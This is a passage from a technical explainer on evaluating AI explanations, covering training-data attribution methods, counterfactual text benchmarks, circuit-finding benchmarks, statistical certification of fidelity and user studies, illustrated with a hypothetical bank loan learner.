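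1. Choose a test case and a number that summarises the output. Ilyas and colleagues used the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class.
2. Draw a random subset of the training set, such as half of it.
3. Train a new network on that subset and record its margin on the test case.
4. Repeat many times.
5. Fit a weighted sum that predicts the margin from the list of examples in the subset.
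6. Compare its predictions with the margins of networks trained on new subsets.

The weighted sum is

predicted margin = θ₀ + Σ θᵢmᵢ

where mᵢ is 1 if the subset contains example i and 0 otherwise. The fitting procedure pushes most of the weights θᵢ to zero, on the assumption that each case depends on few examples. To predict the effect of removing a group of examples, the evaluator adds up their weights.

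The team trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 small training photographs, and almost four million networks in total across two datasets and several subset sizes. On new random halves, the datamodels' predictions correlated above 0.99 with the true margins, averaged over 100 networks per subset. The team also removed between 10 and 1,280 photographs chosen for their likely effect on the test case, a kind of change the datamodels had not been fitted to. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was still 0.98, and 0.94 on a collection of satellite images.

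Datamodels also show why a what-if question about training data has to specify the change. For about half of the CIFAR-10 test photographs, removing fewer than 250 well-chosen training photographs made networks misclassify the image. Mislabelling 35 well-chosen photographs, instead of removing them, had the same effect. So "What if the bank had no records of these borrowers?" and "What if these borrowers had repaid?" can have different answers.

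### The linear datamodeling score

Other methods score each training example without training thousands of networks. To compare them, Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well a method's scores predict the results of retraining. The evaluator draws new subsets of the training data, adds up the scores of the examples in each, and retrains a network on each subset. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between these sums and the retrained networks' outputs, so it compares only their ranks.

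Suppose a method gives four of the bank's records scores of 4, 3, 1 and 0 for their effect on applicant 111's approval score. The evaluator retrains on four pairs of records.

| Records used | Sum of scores | Approval score after retraining | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 7 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 | 0.6 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 3 | 0.7 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 |

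The ranks differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the squared differences sum to 2. For n subsets without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n(n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Real evaluations use 100 to 500 retrained models and average the correlation over many test cases.

The sums in this example run from 1 to 7 and the approval scores from 0.2 to 0.9, but this difference in scale does not affect the LDS. An examiner can therefore use a method with a high LDS to find which removal would matter more, but may still be unable to tell whether either would reverse the decision.

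### Influence functions and TRAK

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a training example from the finished network alone. For a training example zᵢ and a test case z, it is

∇f(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ)

∇L(zᵢ) describes how the network's error on the training example changes with each weight, and therefore how strongly that example pulls on the weights. H, the Hessian, describes how the total training error curves around the final weights, which determines how far they would move if that pull weakened slightly. ∇f(z) converts that movement into a change in the output for the test case.

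The formula assumes that training stopped at a true minimum, where the error rises in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that neural networks usually violate this assumption, because developers rarely train them to convergence and the error surface is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The standard fixes make the formula computable but change what it estimates, so the result may no longer be the effect of leaving one example out. Evaluators also have to assume that they can scale up the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight to estimate the effect of removing it, and that they can add up the effects of single examples to estimate the effect of removing a group.

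TRAK makes a different set of approximations:

1. Treat the network's output as a linear function of its weights near their final values. This reduces the problem to logistic regression, for which statisticians have a formula for the effect of removing one example.
2. Compress each example's gradient (its pull on the weights) with a random projection.
3. Apply the formula.
4. Average over several networks, each trained on a different random subset.
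5. Shrink the scores towards zero, so that small ones become zero.

Park and colleagues found that TRAK could predict the results of retraining about as well as datamodels while running 100 to 1,000 times faster. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyzes TRAK's errors mathematically. Although the linear approximation adds substantial error, it still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Compressing the gradients too far can destroy that separation. The proofs cover only models with fewer weights than training examples, which excludes many modern networks.

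### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the influence function exactly by working backwards through the training run. It gives every training example a weight of 1 and computes how a small change in each weight would have altered the final output. It also fixes the network's initial parameters and the order of the data, so retraining on the same examples always gives the same network.

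In tests that removed a random 1% of the training data, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Earlier methods scored about 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma. Predictions from TRAK and another method, EK-FAC, were also the wrong order of magnitude, while MAGIC's were close to the true values. The size of a predicted change matters for any question about whether a decision would flip.

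*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of MAGIC and compares it with three other methods. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times to get the correct answers for 50 test passages.

| Method | Part of training it uses | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few segments, each treated as uniform | 0.387 |
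| EK-FAC | One saved version of the model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | One saved version, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

MAGIC's accuracy falls as more data are removed, because it extrapolates linearly from the full training set. For each test case, it takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so 100 test cases would take as much as 300 to 500 training runs. It also requires smooth training, in which a slightly larger change to an example's weight has a slightly larger effect, but many standard training routines are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom's simplest remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and analyse only the later steps, but then MAGIC can't measure the effect of data used in those early steps.

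MAGIC and SOURCE also need copies of the model saved during training, but many developers who publish a model's weights release only the final ones. Quirke and colleagues note that outsiders can then use these methods only on fine-tuning they carry out themselves.

### Randomness between training runs

Two networks trained on the same data can treat the same case differently, because training usually starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order. If the bank retrains once without the twelve borrowers and the new learner approves applicant 110, the approval might be due to chance, so the bank needs to compare several learners trained with the twelve against several trained without them.

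Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much this randomness distorts the LDS. They divide the variance between retrainings on the same subset by the variance that comes from the choice of subset, and call the ratio λ. If an evaluator averages R retrainings per subset, ordinary (Pearson) correlation falls from its true value ρ to

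ρ / √(1 + λ/R)

Its effect on rank correlation is similar. For a typical CIFAR-10 test image, λ was 3.43. Even a perfect attribution method would therefore have a correlation of only 1/√4.43 = 0.48 with one retraining per subset, and 0.77 with five. For two language models that started from pretrained weights, λ was much lower, at 0.19 for BERT and 0.39 for GPT-2.

A low LDS can therefore come from a noisy answer key rather than a bad method. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from repeated retrainings on the same subset and correct for it. With two retrainings per subset, they could reproduce the usual five-retraining score using two to five times fewer retrainings overall. Scores from different set-ups are also hard to compare. EK-FAC scored 0.464 in Vary and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, which averaged its results over ten models, but 0.257 in Quirke and colleagues' test.

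As with random outputs, the examiner has to choose whether to repeat the original random draws. Datamodels predict how learners trained on different data would behave on average. MAGIC predicts how one particular learner would have behaved if its training data had changed but its starting weights and data order had stayed the same. If the bank didn't record the weights and order, the examiner should ask what share of retrained learners would approve the applicant.

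### Near-duplicates

Suppose the bank's records include two nearly identical defaulters, and either record alone is enough to make the learner refuse applicant 110. Each record masks the other's effect, as low debt and postcode A did for applicant 101. A method that leaves out one example at a time therefore gives both records a score of zero, although removing both would get the applicant the loan.

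Ilyas and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If each training subset contains most of the data, it will always include some similar photographs, so no single one seems to matter. Subsets containing 10% of the data sometimes omit the whole group, so the datamodel can divide the group's effect among its members. But small subsets can obscure the few examples that an unusual photograph depends on. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) also reports that redundant text makes attribution less accurate for language models.

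Some training data combine in ways that no set of individual scores can represent. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, in which the learner succeeds exactly when it has group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. Training on groups 1 and 3, or on 2 and 4, therefore succeeds, while training on 1 and 2, or on 3 and 4, fails. The two successful pairs together contain each group once, and so do the two failing pairs, so their scores add up to the same total. No set of scores can therefore give both failing pairs lower sums than both successful pairs.

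The paper's alternative is a nonlinear model that predicts the result for a whole subset directly. To check one explanation, an evaluator can more simply find near-copies of the cited examples and retrain without the whole group.

### Language models and the cost of retraining

Each CIFAR-10 network took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, so training 300,000 took about 1,400 processor-hours. If a learner took a day to train, 300,000 retrainings in sequence would take more than 800 years. Measuring the effect of every training example separately would require one retraining per example, which Sindlinger and colleagues call infeasible for large language models. Even the more limited checks in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, took about 5,700 processor-hours.

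Checking a single explanation takes much less computation. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion weights on 130 million tokens (words or pieces of words), then used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved its answers to biosecurity questions. When they retrained the model without the top 10% of tokens, its error on those questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. The bank could likewise remove the twelve cited borrowers from some training runs and twelve random borrowers from others. That would show whether the twelve mattered as a group, but not whether each of them did.

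Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on language models that they trained from scratch, on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every sentence with a particular property, such as a reflexive pronoun or a certain fact, and trained a second model on the rest to confirm that the related ability came from the removed sentences. They then checked whether influence functions pointed to those sentences. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property, and the results varied with the method, the size of the model and the property.

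Many other evaluations skip retraining and check whether a method finds text that states the fact in question. Sindlinger and colleagues cite one such study, by Chang and colleagues, in which TrackStar did worse than a keyword search. But a document can state a fact without being the reason a model learned it. Christoph and colleagues, whom they also cite, found that models recalled some facts even when the researchers could find no training text that mentioned both of the entities the fact connects. So a keyword search can score well on this kind of test without identifying the text that caused the model to learn the fact.

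*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that several recent studies found influence estimates for large language models can correspond only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make. A vendor should therefore have to name its method before anyone sees the list of cited examples. An examiner who cannot retrain the vendor's model has no reliable way to check claims about its original training data, and should limit test questions to fine-tuning that the examiner can repeat.

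## Checking the causal model before relying on it

Any of the five routes can produce a wrong causal model, and an examiner who uses one will mark correct answers wrong. An evaluator should check the model in this order before relying on it:

1. Output fidelity: compare its outputs with the learner's on ordinary inputs that played no part in building it.
2. Interventional fidelity: compare them again after changes that played no part in building it, including kinds of change that the builder never tried.
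3. Baseline: give the same test to a random or trivial model.
4. Stability: repeat the work on other samples and see whether the scores and answers stay the same.
5. Failures: write down where the model is wrong, and ask no questions about those cases.

Suppose an evaluator who has only the hypothetical town's records infers the rule "approve if income is high and the postcode is A". The rule fits the records perfectly. The bank then allows queries, so the evaluator runs the learner on all eight applicants and on every version of them with one field changed. For each of these 24 changes, the evaluator checks whether the rule and the learner agree on whether the decision flips.

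| Check | Result for the inferred rule |
|---|---|
| Output fidelity | 7 of 8 applicants |
| Interventional fidelity | 18 of 24 changes |
| Trivial model that always answers "no difference" | 14 of 24 changes |
| Stability | 100% output fidelity in the town, 88% over all eight applicants |
| Failures | All six wrong answers involve applicant 100 |

The inferred rule scores 18 out of 24 and the trivial model scores 14, so the rule closes only (18 − 14) / (24 − 14) = 40% of the gap between the trivial model and a perfect one. An examiner can still use the rule for any change that neither starts nor ends with applicant 100.

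Nobody can run every case for a real learner, so an evaluator also needs evidence that the method behind the model usually works.

### Texts with planted counterfactuals

Researchers get such evidence by planting the answers. They make the learner or its data themselves, as with the coloured bars and the wolves in snow, so they know what a good method should find. With text, the hard part is knowing what the writer would have written if one concept had been different. CEBaB relied on people to rewrite restaurant reviews. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, instead generate both versions of each text from an explicit causal model:

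1. Draw values for concepts such as gender, age and department, using an equation with random noise for most of them.
2. Draw a persona, which is a few facts about the writer, and a template, which sets the structure of the text.
3. Have GPT-4o write the text from all of these at temperature zero.
4. Set one concept to a new value, keep the noise, persona and template, and recompute every concept that depends on the changed one.
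5. Have GPT-4o write the text again from the new values.
6. Run the learner on both texts. The difference between its outputs is the correct effect.

In the dataset about nurses, for example, the equation for a nurse's department is

department = round(0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise)

with the result kept between 0 and 3. Gender is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, race is 0 for an African American nurse, and departments 1 and 2 are intensive care and psychiatry. If the noise was 0.7, a male African American nurse gets 1.6, which rounds to psychiatry. Making the nurse a woman lowers the sum to 1.1, which rounds to intensive care. One of the published pairs shows this change of gender and department, and the nurse's small talk also changes to suit the new ward.

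Temperature zero prevents random word choices from making the two texts differ in ways that nobody recorded. But each combination of concept values would then yield only one text, and it would be generic. The personas and templates restore the variety, and the two versions still tell the same story because they share a persona and template.

| Dataset | Text | What the learner predicts | Basis for the causal graph | Test pairs |
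|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No violence, verbal or physical | A study of nurses in Minnesota | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | The disease | Known links between diseases and symptoms | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | Quality of the applicant | US labour statistics | 998 |

Toker and colleagues explained five learners. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small Qwen-2.5 on the generated texts, and prompted Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o without training them. The equations that generate the labels can't serve as the answer key, because a learner may not follow them. Changing a nurse's gender shifts the true label probabilities by a total of 1.27, Qwen's predictions by 1.31 and GPT-4o's by only 0.59. The team suspects that GPT-4o's later training made it less sensitive to demographic details.

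### Two measures and eight methods

Error distance is the average of the three errors that CEBaB used, so zero is perfect. Order-faithfulness turns Gat and colleagues' minimum standard into a score. It takes two changes to the same text and checks, for each possible output, whether the explanation is right about which change raises its probability more. Here is an invented case:

| | No violence | Verbal | Physical |
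|---|---|---|---|
| True effect of changing age | +0.20 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| True effect of changing department | −0.10 | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| Explained effect of changing age | +0.05 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Explained effect of changing department | −0.02 | +0.04 | −0.02 |

The explanation gets the order right for "no violence" and "verbal" but wrong for "physical", so it scores 2/3 even though most of its effects are far too small. Choosing the order at random for each output would score about 0.5 on average.

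Five of the eight methods use matching and differ in how they measure similarity between texts. The other three are rewriting by a language model (Gemini 1.5 Pro); LEACE, which erases a concept from the learner's internal representation; and ConceptSHAP, which only ranks concepts for a whole dataset and so has no score for single texts.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
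| Matching by a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted probabilities of all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by exact predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching by DeBERTa without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (disease texts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

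Even the best method puts about a quarter of the comparisons in the wrong order. Its average also makes it look slightly better than it is. The matching network is a DeBERTa trained to predict the same labels, so when the learner is also a DeBERTa, the method compares texts much as the learner does. Its error is 0.16 for DeBERTa but 0.48 for GPT-4o, close to the 0.52 of matching by concept probabilities.

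The omissions matter more to an examiner than the averages. When GPT-4o screened CVs, the three concepts with the largest effects were work experience, education and race. The best method listed education, work experience and age, so an examiner who took the answer key from that list would not ask about race.

### Why rewriting did well before and badly here

On CEBaB, rewriting had a much lower error than matching. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the correct answers were produced. CEBaB's crowdworkers changed as few words as possible, and a language model does the same when asked to change one concept, so models scored well for editing like people. In *LIBERTy*, changing a nurse's gender can also change the nurse's department. Gemini had information about which concepts might change in response, but its rewrites relied on guesses about whether and how they did. Matching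 requires no such guesses because its candidates come from the same causal model as the test texts.

This is a good reason not to use rewriting for total effects when nobody knows the equations of the world, but not a reason to drop it for direct effects, which don't depend on those equations. The team's own comparison of prompts supports this. They say the best prompt is the one that lets other concepts change, but on the CV data the prompt that fixes everything else had a lower error (0.54 against 0.57) and a higher order-faithfulness (0.58 against 0.54). Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model, and a newer one may write better edits, though it still couldn't read the noise terms from the text.

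### What limits the benchmark

GPT-4o, one of the five learners, also wrote the texts. Thirteen annotators found the texts fluent and judged the pairs plausible, with an average rating of 4.44 out of 5. They could recover 94% of the concept values from the texts overall, but only 85% from the CVs. If a CV doesn't make an applicant's race clear, changing the race may have no effect on a learner that would respond to a clearer statement of it.

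Toker and colleagues also chose the causal graphs and equations. Some of their choices are arbitrary, such as numbering four races from 0 to 3 and adding 0.4 to the department score for each step. They reply that the graph need not match the world, because the benchmark measures effects in the learner. That is right for any single effect, but the ranking of methods can depend on the graph. If concepts barely influenced one another, rewriting would involve much less guesswork. An evaluator should look for a benchmark whose concepts influence one another about as much as those in the real task.

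### Networks with known algorithms

Checking claims about a network's internal computation requires a network whose algorithm is already known. Tracr, a compiler, produces one by translating a short program into a transformer's weights. The transformer does what the program specifies, but its weights look nothing like trained weights. *InterpBench* (2024) gets more realistic weights by training 86 small transformers. The training rewards a network for responding to interchange interventions as the Tracr program would, and penalises it if parts outside the planned circuit affect the output. On these networks, an automated search called ACDC found the true circuits much better than learned masks did, and about as well as the best gradient-based method.

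The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced, mostly uses ordinary language models, where the true circuit is unknown. It therefore tests whether a proposed circuit behaves like the whole model. The evaluator replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from an altered prompt and computes

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

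where m is the model's preference for the original prompt's answer over the altered prompt's answer. This is the same rescaling as in the loan example, with an empty circuit as the trivial model. The main score is the average distance between f and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so zero is perfect. The final test uses private data, including names that appear in none of the public examples.

The benchmark's other part tests whether a method can find a given variable inside the model, and scores methods by interchange-intervention accuracy. Rotations trained using the causal model usually did best. Features from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a long list of mostly inactive features, did no better than plain neurons.

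*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later results from other teams. For facts about cities in Llama 3.1, adding a simple non-linear step to the training of the rotations raised average accuracy from 75% to 84% for the continent and from 58% to 70% for the country. It didn't improve accuracy for the carry in addition, which was 54% before and 53% after. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may find variables that the model doesn't contain. Sutter and colleagues gave a general proof of this problem.

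One team applied the stability check while building its circuits, recomputing each connection's score on resampled data and dropping connections whose score kept changing sign. This gave distances of 0.01 to 0.08 on eight of the nine combinations of model and task for which it has scores. But a stable circuit can still be a poor one. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1, the distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the best earlier method.

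The benchmark has gaps that matter for grading. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that the benchmark's circuit test works with whole attention heads and layers, so a good score doesn't establish a claim about neurons. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) observes that such benchmarks test whether a method locates a circuit, not whether anyone can correctly explain what its parts do. An examiner needs that explanation because they can't answer questions about debt or postcodes from a list of attention heads.

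### From planted circuits to trained networks

The networks in *InterpBench* are an easy test, although the paper calls them a worst case, arguing that a method that fails on them will not work on a state-of-the-art model. Each network is very small and runs a single algorithm, whereas a language model does many things with the same parts. Failure on these networks therefore counts against a method, but success is only weak evidence that the method would work on a language model.

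Mueller and colleagues provide direct evidence by running the same methods on a network with a planted circuit and on ordinary models. The planted network and the two ordinary models in the table all complete sentences such as "John gave a drink to". The score for the planted network is the chance that a method ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random one from outside it.

| Method | Planted circuit (1 is perfect) | GPT-2 small (0 is perfect) | Qwen-2.5 (0 is perfect) |
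|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Gradient estimate, averaged over several steps in the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Gradient estimate, replacing parts with their averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Information flow, without interventions | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Exact patching of one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Exact patching did worse than random on the planted circuit but best on GPT-2. The team suggests that the method's long running time forced them to use too few examples. Across the ten methods with scores in every column, the planted ranking has a Spearman correlation of about 0.65 with the ranking on Qwen and about zero with the ranking on GPT-2. The comparison is rough, since it involves one planted network and a different measure, but it gives an evaluator no grounds to pick a method for a trained network from planted results alone.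 It would be safer to plant a known rule in a copy of the actual learner, for instance by training the copy further on loans that follow the rule, and see whether the method finds it.

### How many interventions are enough

Suppose the bank's evaluator randomly draws 100 changes that weren't used to build the model, and the model agrees with the learner on 95 of them. The true rate of agreement could easily be lower or higher than 95%. The exact binomial method gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate by excluding every rate at which a count of 95 or more, or of 95 or fewer, would be too unlikely.

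| Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| 950 of 1,000 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| 100 of 100 | 0.96 to 1 |

An examiner who needs at least 90% agreement can't rely on 95 matches out of 100, because the 95% confidence interval extends below 90%. The interval also assumes independent draws, so ten changes to each of ten applicants provide less evidence than one change to each of 100 applicants. It applies only to the kind of change the evaluator sampled.

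The interval is no longer valid if the evaluator watches the score and stops when it looks good. Someone who plans 100 changes, sees 89 agreements and continues until the rate passes 90% will eventually certify bad models. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this with confidence sequences. These are intervals that have a 95% probability of containing the true rate at every point in the test, so the evaluator can stop at any time.

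The simplest version divides the permitted 5% error among all possible stopping points, giving point n a share of 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²). These shares add up to 5%. After n changes the interval extends on each side of the observed rate by

√(log(2/shareₙ) / (2n))

For 95 out of 100, that is 0.26 on each side, which is too wide to be of much use.

A better version uses betting. To test the claim that the true agreement rate is only 0.90, the evaluator imagines a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets on agreement. Under Asiaee's limit on bets, an agreement multiplies the gambler's money by at most 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.90) = 1.05, and with the same bet a disagreement multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.55. If the claim is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so once the gambler has 20, the evaluator can reject 0.90 and every lower rate. At the maximum bet, that takes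 62 agreements in a row, and each disagreement cancels the gains from about twelve agreements.

Asiaee tested both versions on a network that reads handwritten digits. Each candidate model either kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer or replaced the layer's neurons with 256 combinations of them. The test swapped some of the retained values between two images in both the candidate and the original network, then compared their answers.

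| Candidate | Agreement, 10% of values swapped | Runs to certify 0.90, betting | Runs to certify 0.90, simple version | Agreement, 50% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most variable neurons | 0.990 | 64 | 1,141 | 0.689 |
| Learned combinations | 0.984 | 93 | 1,219 | 0.559 |
| Random neurons | 0.954 | 249 | 3,549 | 0.521 |

Random neurons also receive the certificate, so it is weak evidence without the baseline check. No candidate scores near 0.90 when half the values change, so a certificate is worthless unless it specifies the changes it was tested on. Certificates are also limited evidence about circuits, because a high certified score doesn't mean that the circuit is complete. On the name task in GPT-2 small, restoring 3 attention heads recovered 96.4% of the model's normal behaviour and restoring 13 recovered 97.2%. The betting method certified at least 95% for both, after 840 and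 357 runs respectively.

The method also lets an evaluator look for failures by testing some cases more often than planned. If the evaluator tests high-income applicants from outside postcode A twice as often as the stated plan requires, each of those results gets half weight, so the estimate still applies to the original plan. In the digit test, this roughly doubled the number of runs needed to certify a good model (131 instead of 64), so it is better for finding errors than for showing that there are none. An evaluator who tries 20 models and reports the best should also allow each model only a twentieth of the 5% chance of error.

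Asiaee says that all this concerns estimation. It can't establish that the score measures the right thing, because a matching map that works as a lookup table could also receive a certificate.

### Finding where the model holds

An average of 78% could mean that a model is slightly unreliable everywhere, or that it is perfect for most inputs and useless for the rest. Only in the second case can an examiner still use it, by keeping to the questions it gets right. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, separate the inputs as follows:

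1. Keep only inputs on which the network does its task correctly.
2. Match a variable of the causal model to a place in the network, by a rotation or another method.
3. Link two inputs if swapping the variable between them, in either direction, has the effect that the causal model predicts. Then search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked.
4. Train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group.

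They first trained a small GPT-2 to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are simple comparisons. They matched the final answer to a place in the middle of the network, with an accuracy of about 78%. The inputs split cleanly into those where "A and B" is false and those where it is true. When "A and B" is false, the answer is simply C, so a place that held only C could be mistaken for one that held the answer. They therefore added "A and B" to the causal model as a separate variable. Repeating the procedure on that variable separated A from B and showed that the network doesn't use the equivalent formula "(A or C) and (B or C)", which no test of outputs could have revealed.

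A harder case involved Gemma 2 2B, which read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The causal model had one variable, the position of the relevant statement in the list. Only 24% of pairs were linked. The group found by the search consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. Sorting new inputs by that description gave 90% accuracy within the group, and sorting them by the network's internal features gave 98%. An examiner could reasonably ask how Gemma finds the second statement in a list, but not how it finds the sixth.

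A high score within a group can still be misleading. Li and colleagues also tried to isolate the language of a city in Llama 3.1 8B, but the match was only 14.3% accurate. The search produced one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with about 98% accuracy. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a match that did nothing would also pass. Before accepting a region, the evaluator has to run the trivial model inside it and check that the variable varies there.

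## Testing users against the causal model

Once the evaluator knows which questions the causal model gets right, the bank can use it to test people. A sound test takes seven steps:

1. Use the reference model to list what-if questions, such as whether changing one field on a form would alter the decision.
2. List the misconceptions that users are likely to have, and favour questions that someone with one of those misconceptions would get wrong.
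3. Remove any question about a case that the explanations cover.
4. Divide users at random into a group that sees explanations and a group that sees the same cases and decisions without them.
5. Ask both groups the same questions.
6. Run the learner on each altered case and mark the answers against its output. Rely on the reference model's answer only where nobody can run the learner.
7. Compare the two groups' scores.

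Suppose the bank expects three misconceptions among users: that the decision depends on income alone, that an applicant needs a high income and low debt, and that an applicant needs a high income and postcode A. The bank shows users a form without the decision and asks whether one specific change to the form would change the decision.

| Form and change | Learner | "Income decides" | "Income and low debt" | "Income and postcode A" |
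|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, postcode to A | changes | same | same | changes |
| 100, debt to high | changes | same | changes | same |
| 000, income to high | changes | changes | changes | same |
| 111, debt to low | same | same | changes | same |
| 101, postcode to other | same | same | same | changes |
| 010, income to high | same | changes | same | same |

A user with any one of these beliefs would answer correctly for 18 of the 24 possible single-field changes, or 75%. On these six questions, the scores fall to 50%, 67% and 50%, and a user who gives the same answer every time also scores 50%. Each belief produces a different pattern of errors, so the bank can also find out what a user has misunderstood.

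*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) explains the reasons for several of these steps. In three earlier studies, people predicted outputs for the same inputs that the explanations described. An explanation from LIME, for example, includes the learner's predicted probability, so a reader can copy the answer without understanding the learner. Hase and Bansal also chose cases so that the learner got half of them wrong. Otherwise, someone who knows the subject could score well by giving the true answer and ignoring the learner.

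The group without explanations is necessary because people learn a lot from examples alone. Before seeing any explanations, Hase and Bansal's participants correctly predicted 63% of one network's outputs for film reviews and 71% of another's for personal records.

### What a questionnaire can measure

Asking users whether they understood takes much less effort than testing them. On the System Causability Scale, from *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50. In the paper's example, a doctor at the Ottawa Hospital used the scale to rate the Framingham risk tool, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from seven inputs, including age, smoking and cholesterol.

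| Statement, in brief | Doctor's rating |
|---|---|
| The data included all relevant known causal factors in enough detail | 3 |
| I understood the explanations in the context of my work | 5 |
| I could change the level of detail | 5 |
| I needed no support to understand the explanations | 5 |
| The explanations helped me to understand causality | 5 |
| I could use the explanations with what I already knew | 3 |
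| I found no inconsistencies between explanations | 5 |
| Most people would learn to understand the explanations quickly | 3 |
| I needed no further references, such as guidelines | 4 |
| The explanations came promptly and efficiently | 5 |

The ratings add up to 43, so the score is 0.86. This is easy to misread as a percentage, but the lowest possible score is 0.2, and a user who is neutral about everything gives 0.6. The paper also warns that the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" may not equal the other steps, which makes it doubtful whether anyone should add the ratings.

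The causability scale is based on the System Usability Scale, which John Brooke created in 1986 to assess user interfaces. Brooke alternated favourable and unfavourable statements, so a respondent who ticks "agree" ten times scores in the middle of the range. On the causability scale, agreement always raises the score, so the same respondent scores 0.8.

More seriously, none of the ten statements has a right answer, so an applicant who believed a false explanation could strongly agree with all of them. The scale records how users feel about an explanation, which is a reasonable way to measure satisfaction, one part of causability. But an examiner must time users to measure efficiency and ask them what-if questions to measure causal understanding.

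One doctor's ratings of one tool show how the score is calculated, but they don't show whether people who give high scores understand more. The paper announced an evaluation study in medicine. Two years later, Di Martino and Delmastro still said in *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (2022) that standard metrics for the quality of explanations were missing. Several experiments have compared other self-reports with test scores. They are only indirect evidence about this scale, but most of them had similar results.

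### Do explanations help people predict a learner?

Hase and Bansal ran 39 tests with 32 undergraduates, who made 2,166 predictions. In one kind of test, students studied 16 examples and then predicted the outputs for new inputs. In the other, they saw an input with its output and predicted the output for an altered version. They took each test first without explanations and then with one of five kinds of explanation.

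Two of the 20 comparisons showed a clear gain, and the other 18 were inconclusive. LIME raised accuracy on the personal records by 11 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 20), and explanations that compared the input with a typical example raised accuracy on altered inputs by 10 points (1 to 18). At the usual 5% threshold, one comparison in 20 would look clear by chance on average even if no explanation worked, so these two results are less secure than they appear. Hase and Bansal attribute any gain to the explanations, but the students answered the same questions twice, and practice may have helped. A separate group that takes the test twice without explanations would show whether it did.

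To help users predict how a network will respond to a changed input, an explanation has to apply to that input. In one test, the network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and students had to predict its response after "bittersweet" became "teary" and two other words changed. One explanation was the rule that reviews containing "bittersweet" are positive. The rule may well be accurate, but it doesn't cover a review without that word. After seeing explanations of this review, students got only 7 of 13 answers right.

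Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Higher ratings were not reliably associated with correct predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A combination of four kinds of explanation received some of the highest ratings without clearly improving students' predictions.

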